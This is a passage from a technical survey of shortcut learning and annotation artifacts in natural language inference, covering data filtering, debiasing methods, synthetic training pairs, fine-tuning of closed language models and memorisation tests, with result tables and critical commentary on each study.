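In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) used a cruder measure on Chinese question pairs. They called a word biased if it appeared at least three times and at least 80% of its examples had the same label. If two labels are equally common, a word that appears three times has a one-in-four chance of qualifying by luck. Even so, the loss of the three models they trained fell faster on examples with biased words, which made up 41% of the training set.

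### Generating pairs and filtering out their cues

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used the *z* statistic to build new versions of SNLI and MNLI:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, on the original dataset so that it writes a premise, a label and a hypothesis to fit the label. Also train it to give a hypothesis a low probability when the label is wrong.
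2. Generate many pairs. Discard those whose label gets a low probability from a RoBERTa model trained on the original dataset.
3. Build the new dataset in batches. Before adding each batch, calculate *z* for every feature and label in the data accepted so far, and list the highest-scoring features for each label.
4. Reject any new pair that combines a label with a feature on that label's list.

The features are single words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. If "sleeping" is on the list for contradiction, the filter rejects further contradiction examples that contain the word but can still accept entailment examples that do, so the link between "sleeping" and contradiction weakens as the dataset grows.

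When Wu and colleagues applied the filter to pairs that GPT-2 had generated from SNLI, it rejected about 85% of them. They therefore trained GPT-2 further on original pairs that the filter accepted, and lowered the probability of the words that had caused rejections.

They combined the old and new pairs in several ways. *Z-Aug* keeps the whole original dataset and adds generated pairs that avoid its strongest cues. *Seq-Z* also filters the original dataset. For MNLI, both versions have about 744,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as the original. The table shows BERT's accuracy. The last two columns are averages over five runs, while the MNLI scores come from the run that did best on the development set.

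| Training data | MNLI, matched | MNLI Hard, matched | HANS | Collection of adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.1% | 75.9% | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| Z-Aug | 85.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 74.3% |
| Seq-Z | 83.4% | 79.2% | 67.7% | 75.4% |

Seq-Z's 13-point gain on HANS has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is not due to chance. A greater tendency to predict non-entailment cannot explain it either, because half of the HANS pairs are entailed. But the gain over MNLI could come from filtering, from nearly doubling the data, or from using a RoBERTa model to select the pairs, which may have transferred some of that model's knowledge. Comparing Seq-Z with Z-Aug, which is the same size, better isolates the effect of filtering the original pairs. Seq-Z scored 5 points higher on HANS, but the standard error is about 3 points, so this difference could be chance. Its lower score on ordinary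 MNLI is expected, since filtering removes cues that also work on MNLI's test set.

Stronger models benefited less. The larger RoBERTa gained only 0.3 points on the Hard part of matched MNLI. On HANS it rose from 75.7% to 78.7%, a gain again small enough to be chance. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that better pretrained models already make good use of the counterexamples in MNLI.

### The limits of balancing

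Wu and colleagues balanced a chosen list of features. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that a short list leaves shortcuts in the data and a complete one would leave nothing to learn. Their toy example is a training set for judging sentiment:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

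Each word appears once with each label, so every word has a *z* of zero. A model can still get all four right by memorising the two-word phrases, but it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the phrases too would require "very good" to appear equally often as positive and negative, and the training set would then contain no information about sentiment. The same is true of any dataset in which every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, is balanced across the labels.

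This proves that complete balance is useless, but Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing removes some cues and can improve generalization. They leave open whether any intermediate amount of balancing would remove every shortcut and still leave enough to learn from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe a cycle in which researchers filter a dataset until current models do badly on it, and larger models then solve it within a year or two. Scores on HellaSwag, for example, rose from 47% to 93%. They think the larger models find subtler cues. Rising scores alone are weak evidence for this, since models that had improved at the task would also score higher.

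They also object that some of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume that the recipient is happy. A dataset with as many unhappy recipients as happy ones would teach a model not to assume this.

In NLI, this objection is much stronger against balancing combinations of words from the two sentences than against balancing words in the hypothesis, which is most of what Wu and colleagues did. The word "cat" in a hypothesis doesn't help predict whether the hypothesis follows from its premise, so balancing it loses nothing. But a premise about a dog often does entail a hypothesis about an animal, and balancing that combination across the three labels would hide the fact that dogs are animals.

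Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models richer context, let them ask the user or decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and replace large-scale fine-tuning with a few examples or none.

### Suppressing one cue and strengthening another

Cues missing from the list are also a problem for methods that change how the model trains, not the data. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested three such methods on BERT in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*. All three use a second model that relies only on a known cue.

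*Reweighting* multiplies the loss on each pair by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability that the second model gives the correct label, and then rescales the weights within each batch. For example, if the cue is right for 90 pairs out of 100, *b* might be 0.9 for those pairs and 0.1 for the 10 counterexamples. Each group then has a total weight of 9, so the cue no longer helps.

*Product of experts* adds the two models' log probabilities during training, so the main model gains little by learning what the second model already predicts. *Confidence regularization* makes the main model less certain about pairs that can be classified from the cue alone.

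Ravichander and colleagues built six datasets, each with two planted cues, and gave the methods information about only one. One dataset tests synonyms and antonyms with pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness". For the known cue, the verb was changed, and "like" indicated entailment while "love" indicated non-entailment. The hidden cue was an added opening, "What we think" or "What we believe", which was the same in both sentences of entailed pairs and different in the other pairs.

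The table shows how often BERT's predictions agreed with each cue on the three datasets made of sentences. The cues were independent of the correct answer in this test, so 50% agreement means the cue had no influence.

| Dataset and cue | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, known cue | 90.2% | 48.6% | 49.5% | 41.8% |
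| Synonyms, hidden cue | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Logic, known cue | 84.7% | 49.2% | 49.5% | 55.3% |
| Logic, hidden cue | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Commonsense, known cue | 92.4% | 47.4% | 47.7% | 68.3% |
| Commonsense, hidden cue | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |

Reweighting and product of experts almost eliminated the known cue's influence, but they increased the hidden cue's influence on all six datasets. Confidence regularization did so less consistently. None of the three methods made BERT much better at the tasks. On synonym pairs with neither cue, it scored 67.6% after ordinary training and 66.6% to 70.1% with the three methods.

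The researchers planted a hidden cue that was easy to use, and a real dataset may not contain a substitute that is as easy. The experiment shows that the shift can happen, but not how often. It also tested training methods rather than filters, though a filter has the same weakness in principle, because any cue missing from its list remains as useful as before. However, Wu and colleagues' data raised BERT's scores on several kinds of test at once, including tests of hypothesis cues and of word overlap, so BERT had not simply exchanged one of those shortcuts for the other. Combining product of experts with Z-Aug raised the HANS score from 63.4% to 68.8%.

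### New pairs modelled on ambiguous ones

Researchers can avoid listing cues by choosing pairs according to how a model responds to them. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, did this with MNLI in four stages:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on MNLI and find the most ambiguous quarter of the pairs. For each one, find the four pairs with the same label that RoBERTa represents most similarly.
2. Show these five pairs to GPT-3 and have it write five new ones like them.
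3. Remove copies and other obvious failures. Run the remaining pairs through the versions of RoBERTa saved during training, measure how much the probability of each label varies between versions, and keep the half with the most variation.
4. Have two crowdworkers label each pair. They may also revise or discard it.

In one ambiguous MNLI pair, the premise is that each part has a 5% probability of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that each part has a 95% chance of having a defect. From this and similar pairs, GPT-3 produced the pair "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied". Nobody had to identify or describe the pattern. People assigned the label afterwards, so GPT-3 did not have to get it right.

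Workers reviewed 118,724 pairs, of which 107,885 became the WANLI dataset. They revised only 3.5% of the pairs in the dataset. Liu and colleagues wanted workers to improve the text but thought that too much freedom to rewrite it could bring back annotation artifacts.

The labels are less certain than the revision rate might suggest. On unrevised pairs, the two workers' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both workers used each label about as often as it appears in the final dataset, they agreed on roughly three-quarters of these pairs. When they disagreed, the team chose one of their two labels at random, so WANLI probably contains many debatable labels, as one might expect of a dataset modelled on ambiguous pairs.

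Even so, RoBERTa did better on eight outside test sets when trained on WANLI than when trained on MNLI, which is about four times as large. The improvement was 11% on HANS and 9% on Adversarial NLI. WANLI also worked better than MNLI combined with other NLI datasets, so the quantity of data can't explain its advantage.

WANLI's pairs imitate difficult ones in MNLI. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead generated entirely new pairs for different domains, according to Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). Hosseini and colleagues dealt with unreliable machine labels by fine-tuning the model that generated the data, whereas people labelled WANLI's pairs. Avoiding the cost of human labelling let them produce about 671,000 pairs, over six times as many as WANLI's training set has. WANLI adds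 kinds of reasoning that are rare in MNLI, while new domains add vocabulary and subjects missing from it.

### Whether generated data has artifacts of its own

A language model can copy cues from the dataset it imitates and add cues of its own. Wu and colleagues saw this copying when their filter rejected 85% of the pairs GPT-2 generated, and they warned that adding the unfiltered pairs to SNLI would strengthen SNLI's existing cues. However, the filter would reject some pairs even from a clean dataset, because it lists a fixed number of top-scoring features for each label, however low their scores are. The 85% is therefore not the share of bad pairs.

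GPT-4's many contradictions about swimming, which Proebsting and Poliak found, are an example of the second problem.

Yet Liu and colleagues found fewer of the known cues in WANLI than in MNLI. The prompts may explain the difference. Proebsting and Poliak gave their models the same sample sentences for every premise, whereas Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 a different group of five pairs each time, so no single sample could influence the whole of WANLI. People also chose WANLI's labels after GPT-3 had written the text, while Proebsting and Poliak's models wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, which encourages stock ways of contradicting a caption. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so this explanation is only plausible. Checking for known cues also can't rule out new ones peculiar to GPT-3.

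### What fine-tuning on SNLI does to a large language model

Most of the evidence on training data comes from encoder models, which researchers can train however they like. Companies that sell access to larger language models often let customers fine-tune the models on their own examples, but not change the training procedure. They also charge by the amount of data. Stacey and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs costs about $5, and that adding Wu and colleagues' generated pairs would cost about $300.

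They fine-tuned three closed models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on eleven outside sets. Six counted as hard because fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them: the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, WANLI, a set of implied entailments from a dataset called INLI, and COPA-NLI, which asks which of two causes or effects is more likely. The five easier sets were the two halves of MNLI, the rest of INLI, the fact-checking set FEVER and the science set SciTail. For two of the models, the table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning:

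| Model | SNLI | Hard outside sets | Easier outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.02% → 92.47% | 64.75% → 59.62% | 83.03% → 79.63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.39% → 92.61% | 76.85% → 65.90% | 79.15% → 81.38% |

Both models improved greatly on SNLI and became much worse on the hard sets. SNLI's narrowness may not explain the whole drop. Before fine-tuning, the models' prompts included three worked examples and the models reasoned step by step, whereas the fine-tuned models had not been trained to write out their reasoning. The definition of "hard" also exaggerates GPT-4o-mini's drop, because a set could qualify if the model's score on it fell below 70% during fine-tuning. The first round of Adversarial NLI qualified this way, with the score falling from 77.00% to 65.98%.

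Comparing fine-tuned models with each other avoids both problems. When the team increased the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 SNLI pairs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.18% to 92.78%. Its accuracy outside SNLI did not improve, falling from 80.95% to 79.18% on the easier sets and staying at about 59.6% on the hard sets.

The fine-tuned language models still did far better on unfamiliar data than encoders. DeBERTa-large, trained on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, averaged 48.42% on the hard sets, about 11 points below GPT-4o-mini, though the two scored nearly the same on the easier sets. Stacey and colleagues concluded that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. That is reasonable for new work, but it also means that a method that helped BERT in 2020 needs retesting before anyone relies on it for a large language model.

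### Replacing 1,500 pairs out of 10,000

To improve the fine-tuned models without raising the cost, Stacey and colleagues replaced 500 random pairs of each label with 500 others of the same label, keeping the total at 10,000 pairs. Any change in accuracy then comes from the kind of data, not its quantity or label balance.

One method chose the SNLI pairs about which the fine-tuned model was least certain. It measured uncertainty by entropy,

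*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

summed over the three labels. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give an entropy of 1.08, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. The calculation needs only the model's output probabilities, which were available for GPT-4o-mini but not for the other two models.

Another method joined three hypotheses with the same premise into one. The joined hypothesis is a contradiction if any part contradicts the premise, neutral if no part does but at least one is neutral, and an entailment if all three parts are entailed. The table gives averages over five runs of GPT-4o-mini. The last column is based on one researcher's judgments of the labels of 50 pairs per method.

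| Replacement pairs | Hard outside sets | Easier outside sets | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.62% | 79.63% | 4% |
| Random SNLI pairs | 59.51% | 79.16% | – |
| Pairs with the highest entropy | 61.07% | 80.28% | 24% |
| Pairs that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult | 60.46% | 79.92% | 16% |
| Three hypotheses joined | 60.77% | 78.93% | – |
| Pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong | 59.39% | 78.62% | 54% |

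Choosing the pairs that the model got wrong did not help because it brought in too many bad labels. Choosing uncertain pairs gave the largest gain on the hard sets, 1.45 points, but this was not statistically significant over five runs. The team then did 20 runs, and the gain was 0.94 points and significant.

Even the result from 20 runs is weaker evidence of a general benefit than it seems. About four-fifths of the gain came from COPA-NLI, where accuracy rose from 56.45% to 60.89% and guessing would score 50%. No other hard set changed by as much as one point. Repeating the experiment with MNLI as the training data gave better evidence. The average gain was 1.42 points, and although COPA-NLI did not improve, accuracy rose by about 2 points on each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI and on INLI's implied entailments. Uncertain pairs seem to help a little on hard data, but it is difficult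 to predict which hard sets will benefit.

Using more of them did not further improve accuracy on the hard sets. When Stacey and colleagues replaced 30% or 45% of the training set instead of 15%, accuracy on those sets was 59.41% and 60.21%, respectively, while accuracy on the easier sets kept rising. They suggested that difficult pairs had become too common in the training data.

### Simple and complex synthetic pairs

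The replacements can also come from the language model itself. Stacey and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write pairs for 51 kinds of text, including legal contracts, song lyrics and instructions given on a submarine. In the *short and simple* version, the premise and hypothesis are one sentence each. In the *long and complex* version, the premise has four sentences, and the model was prompted to write a hypothesis that depends on more than one part of it, for example by contradicting one sentence while mentioning something from another. To reduce labelling errors, they had the model label each pair eight times and kept only the pairs that got the same label every time.

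The next table gives accuracy on the hard sets and then on the easier ones. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over using no replacements.

| Replacement pairs | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.62% / 79.63% | 65.90% / 81.38% | 59.48% / 82.51% |
| Short and simple | 58.81% / 83.29%* | 64.40% / 83.63%* | 56.45% / 83.64% |
| Long and complex | 60.87%* / 82.24%* | 68.72%* / 83.53%* | 58.24% / 83.78% |

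Simple pairs probably help on the easier sets because the pairs cover many kinds of text, and those sets differ from SNLI's photo captions mainly in subject and style. Adding simple pairs to MNLI training data, which already covers five genres, did not improve accuracy on the easier sets, which supports this explanation. The pairs did not need to match the test's subjects, since pairs generated for MNLI's own genres raised GPT-4o-mini's score on MNLI no more than pairs from other domains did.

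The simple pairs did not help with the hard sets, and Stacey and colleagues think this is because the reasoning in the pairs was too easy. On a ten-point scale of difficulty, the simple pairs averaged 3.40, compared with 3.84 for SNLI and 4.52 for the complex pairs. Judging by the scores on individual sets, the simple pairs may have taught GPT-4o-mini to accept only what a premise states outright. Its average fell almost entirely because its score on INLI's implied entailments dropped from 61.42% to 52.02%. In one of these entailments, neighbours whisper as a woman throws litter onto her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that the neighbours dislike how she neglects the lawn. On WANLI and the first round of Adversarial NLI, the simple pairs raised accuracy by about 3 points.

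The complex pairs left GPT-4o-mini's score on implied entailments unchanged and raised its scores on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI by 2 to 3 points. Without the check for agreement between labels, the average on the hard sets with these pairs was 58.61%, lower than with no synthetic data.

Cohere's Command R was an exception. The complex pairs lowered its accuracy on the hard sets by 1.24 points, and its gains on the easier sets were not significant. The other two models each trained on pairs they had generated themselves, but Command R trained on GPT-4o-mini's pairs because generating its own was slow. That might explain the difference, but the team did not test this by training Gemini on another model's pairs. The evidence that complex data helps on both kinds of test therefore comes from two models.

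All these gains are relative to a model already fine-tuned on SNLI. Simple pairs brought GPT-4o-mini back to about its original accuracy on the easier sets. On the hard sets, even with complex pairs, GPT-4o-mini scored 60.87%, down from 64.75% before any fine-tuning, and Gemini scored 68.72%, down from 76.85%. Some of the outside test sets may have been in the models' pretraining data, which could have inflated the original scores. Unless that accounts for the whole drop, anyone who needs these models mainly for difficult and unfamiliar text would do better not to fine-tune them on SNLI.

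## Large language models prompted without task training

A large language model can answer NLI questions without fine-tuning on an NLI dataset. The user writes a prompt that contains the premise, the hypothesis and the possible answers, sometimes with a few solved examples. Because the model hasn't been fine-tuned to reproduce one dataset's labels, it is less likely to pick up that dataset's annotation artifacts. Any shortcuts it uses would have to come from its earlier training or from the examples in the prompt. Users can't diversify the training data, so they can only change the prompt.

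### Memorised statements and word frequency

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found two shortcuts that come from pretraining. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on short pairs such as "Geysers are common to New Zealand" and "Geysers are found in New Zealand", where the first sentence entails the second but not the reverse. Each prompt included four solved examples because the models did little better than guessing without them.

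To separate inference from memory, the team replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one and kept the hypothesis unchanged. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail that he is a politician from Texas. The team also asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, without showing it a premise. Models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to answer that the random premise entailed the hypothesis when they had called the hypothesis true as when they had not. Some of those answers were right, since a manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises entailed their hypotheses.

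Names seem to trigger these memories. When the team replaced the names in both sentences with other common names, which doesn't change the correct label, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 accepted fell from 92.3% to 55.3%.

The other shortcut is to answer "entailment" when the premise's verb phrase is rarer than the hypothesis's. This often works because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as "sprinting" entails "running". With random premises and masked names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise's verb phrase was the rarer one.

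Relying on memory can make a model look much better than it is. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where relying on memory gives the right answer and 10.8 on pairs where it gives the wrong one, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

LLaMA and PaLM had only been through pretraining, so later tuning did not cause these biases. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) also attributes this reliance on memory to pretraining, and it attributes the success of hypothesis-only classifiers to dataset artifacts. Balancing an NLI dataset would therefore not remove the reliance on memory. HANS can't detect it either, because its sentences describe unnamed people, such as an actor advising a lawyer, about whom a model has no memorized facts. LLaMA and PaLM are old, but McKenna and colleagues reported the same tendency in GPT-4.

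### Prompts and model size

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 3,000 examples from each group in HANS. They compared prompts with no examples, prompts with three examples from MNLI, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs, both averaged over the three groups.

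| Model | No examples | Three MNLI examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% / 85% | 94% / 88% | 96% / 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% / 61% | 94% / 24% | 73% / 57% |
| LLaMA 2, 7B | 70% / 37% | 59% / 56% | 66% / 41% |
| LLaMA 2, 13B | 98% / 16% | 92% / 24% | 55% / 58% |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | 69% / 43% | 100% / 3% | 72% / 47% |

GPT-4 averaged about 90% across the entailed and non-entailed halves with every prompt. For the weaker models, the prompt mostly changed which answer they gave more often. Adding three MNLI examples to the prompt made GPT-3.5 much more accurate on entailed pairs but much less accurate on non-entailed pairs, lowering its average from 63% to 59%. Yuan and colleagues suggested that models pick up biases from the examples.

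They also concluded that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, citing a 40.9-point gain in accuracy for the 13B LLaMA 2 on non-entailed constituent pairs. But the model's accuracy on entailed constituent pairs fell by 42 points, so it had not become better at telling the two kinds apart.

Their claim that larger models use shortcuts more, unless they reason step by step, has a similar weakness. With examples in the prompt, the largest LLaMA 2 model did answer "entailment" almost every time. Without examples, it did slightly better than the smallest on non-entailed pairs, and the middle-sized model did worst. Across the entailed and non-entailed halves, all three sizes averaged between 51% and 59% with every prompt in the table, so none could do the task reliably.

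In the negation test, GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI pairs still fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the hypothesis ended with an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red". Yuan and colleagues found that the model answered "contradiction" more often, which suggests that it relied partly on negation words. However, one of their six phrases, "history never change", is not obviously true, so "neutral" could be a defensible answer for pairs that include it.

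*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) reports newer scores on both HANS and ANLI. Every prompt contained eight solved examples, taken from SNLI for the HANS test and from ANLI's first round for the ANLI tests. In the paper's new method, each example also explained why each of the three labels might be right, and the model had to write the same three explanations for the new pair before choosing a label. The table shows accuracy first with plain examples and then with explanations.

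| Model | HANS | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% → 88.9% | 64.4% → 70.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% → 88.4% | 67.5% → 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% → 85.4% | 63.5% → 69.4% |
| Phi-4 | 81.0% → 84.5% | 63.9% → 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 74.7% → 81.7% | 51.6% → 55.1% |

GPT-4o's 88% on HANS is far above the 52.4% that *UNMASK* reports for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. But Honda and Oka give only total scores, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o still errs mostly by predicting entailment. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports the two halves of HANS separately, which is better practice.

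The explanations helped on both suites but lowered accuracy on SNLI for four of the five models, by up to 7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of the benefit on ANLI came from reasoning of any kind. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step, without explanations in the examples, raised its score by over 4 points on every round.

### Removing words from the test pairs

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested newer models by deleting words that a person would need to label a pair. If a model still labels the pair correctly when every noun is missing, it may be using cues in the remaining words or may have seen the pair during pretraining.

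They tested eight large language models on MNLI and ANLI, with fine-tuned encoders for comparison. Seven of the eight answered directly, and Grok 4.7 reasoned first. Besides removing nouns, they removed verbs, shuffled the words, hid the premise, or kept only nouns and verbs. Since the models differ in ordinary accuracy, the measure is how much of its performance above chance a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

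where s_clean is the score on intact pairs, s_pert the score on altered pairs and c the score expected from guessing. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI, for example, scored 87.8% on intact pairs and had an R of 72 without nouns. With three labels, guessing scores 33.3%, so its accuracy without nouns was about 33.3 + 0.72 × (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72.5%.

| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R without nouns |
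|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

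The systems that answer directly all kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

Deleting words pushes these models towards one answer, which can lower R. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs, and its raw accuracy implies an R of 22. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all pairs before picking the highest-scoring label, which raised R to 49. Mistral and Grok did not supply the necessary scores, so their R values may be too low.

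Prompting the OLMo models with five examples that had their nouns removed worked no better overall than prompting them with five ordinary examples. Encoders do adapt when they are trained on such text. Training RoBERTa on MNLI pairs without nouns raised its accuracy on such pairs from 72.8% to 77.7%.

The gap between MNLI and ANLI shows that the remaining words are more useful in MNLI, but it does not necessarily show that models use them as shortcuts. ANLI's questions may legitimately depend more on the removed words. For example, removing numbers hardly affected the open models on MNLI but eliminated about 30% of their above-chance performance on ANLI, which has many questions about dates and ages.

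Hiding the premise is a more direct test of hypothesis cues. With the premise hidden, six of the models kept 17–39% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, so giveaway words help even models not fine-tuned for this study. On ANLI they kept 15–37%, and three of the six kept more than on MNLI. ANLI has cues of its own, but its hypotheses also make claims about real people and places. A model may have learned whether such a claim is true, as McKenna and colleagues' experiments suggest.

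Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a clearer case of this in BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions paired with evidence passages. A classifier that used only the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. Yet five language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

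### Whether the models had seen the test pairs

MNLI has been public for years, so models may have memorised its test pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

1. They hid one word of a pair and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the pair, the model guessed 29% of the MNLI words and 27–34% of the ANLI words.
2. They measured how probable Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 32B found the rarest words in each pair. For OLMo, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar. Qwen showed no such pattern.
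3. They searched OLMo's public pretraining data for 13-word stretches of the test pairs. They found 72% and 71% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely turned up (1–4%).

The premises in ANLI's first two rounds come from Wikipedia, so a match there shows that a model has probably read the source passage, not that it has seen the test question. MNLI had fewer matches than those rounds, but models retained more on MNLI, whereas memorisation would produce the opposite pattern.

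The researchers then compared pairs whose premises were in the pretraining data with pairs whose premises were not. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically significant difference, with some favoring each group. Chance alone would produce about 4. On average, the pairs with pretraining premises had no advantage.

This is good evidence that exposure to the premises doesn't explain the results. The evidence about exposure to whole test pairs is weaker, because the search covered the data for OLMo 2, not OLMo 3, and would miss reworded copies. The search also looked only for test pairs, and a model could have learned to use the dataset's cues as shortcuts by reading MNLI's training pairs.

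To check for such cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated Gururangan and colleagues' split of MNLI into Easy pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and Hard pairs, which it gets wrong. Removing nouns reduced Qwen's accuracy by 2.0 points less on the Easy pairs than on the Hard ones, and that of the two OLMo models by 4.0 and 7.5 points less, as the shortcut explanation predicts. GPT-4o instead lost 9.2 points more on the Easy pairs, and the other models showed no reliable difference. The MNLI results therefore only partly support this explanation.

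### New pairs with and without cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs, mostly from sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Models trained before the pairs were written cannot have memorised them. Two language models outside the study wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept a pair if its labels matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem. This left 168 MNLI-style pairs, 148 cue-free pairs and 52 pairs made from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia sentence.

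The table gives the range over all eight models, except that Grok did not take the test with only nouns and verbs.

| | MNLI-style pairs | Cue-free pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions that contain a negation word | 39% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Models' accuracy on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| R without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

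Every model retained more on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were missing, which memorisation can't explain. The difference is small for some models, such as DeepSeek (53 versus 49). All eight models were tested on the same few hundred pairs, so their results aren't independent. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, which may account for some of the gap.

When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed in all seven models tested. This deletion removes function words such as "not" and "never", the best-known cues in MNLI, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the reversal as a sign that the advantage had come from those cues. But deleting "not" also changes what a sentence means. For example, deleting it from the hypothesis "The museum did not reopen" makes the hypothesis agree with the premise "The museum reopened", so a model that understood negation perfectly would now answer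 "entailment". The reversal therefore fits the shortcut explanation, but a model that used no shortcuts could also produce it.

The scores on intact pairs are the most relevant to ordinary use. All eight models got 93–98% of the cue-free pairs right, only 1 to 5 points below their scores on the MNLI-style pairs. The models therefore don't need cues when the sentences are complete, although they can use them when the important words are missing. The MNLI results are consistent with this. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the Easy pairs and 87.4% on the Hard ones, a gap of about 6 points, compared with over 20 for the models that Gururangan and colleagues tested in 2018.

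These models' scores of 93–98% are probably higher than they would be on more varied text without cues. Keeping only pairs with undisputed labels removes the difficult ones, and the models were much more accurate on the new MNLI-style pairs than on MNLI. Most pairs had only one rater, and no rater was a native English speaker. All the tests were in English and used one prompt per task.

### Models that reason before answering

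Grok 4.7 was the only model to do better on intact ANLI pairs than on MNLI, and it retained almost as much without nouns on ANLI (38) as on MNLI (43). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat it as an exception and state that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI, but their figures for Mistral (36 and 23) don't fit that statement. Grok was tested on only 400 pairs per task, so sampling error could move its MNLI figure by about 12 points either way. As the researchers caution, one model tested on so few pairs can't establish that reasoning removes the contrast between MNLI and ANLI.

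Reasoning may also change how a model interprets a sentence. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only how much each model reasoned. They gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Most people would say yes, although the sentence is strictly true even if all of them play. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning made the stricter reading of "some" or "or" significantly more common. The everyday reading of "some" became 51 points less common for Qwen3-32B, and 21 points less common for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it became 9 points more common.

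This matters for NLI because the labels in SNLI and MNLI are based on the everyday sense of "follows". If a reasoning model applies a stricter sense, its answers will differ from some of those labels, and its score will fall for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. That might partly explain Grok's 71.8% on MNLI, though this is a guess.

### What the old suites can still measure

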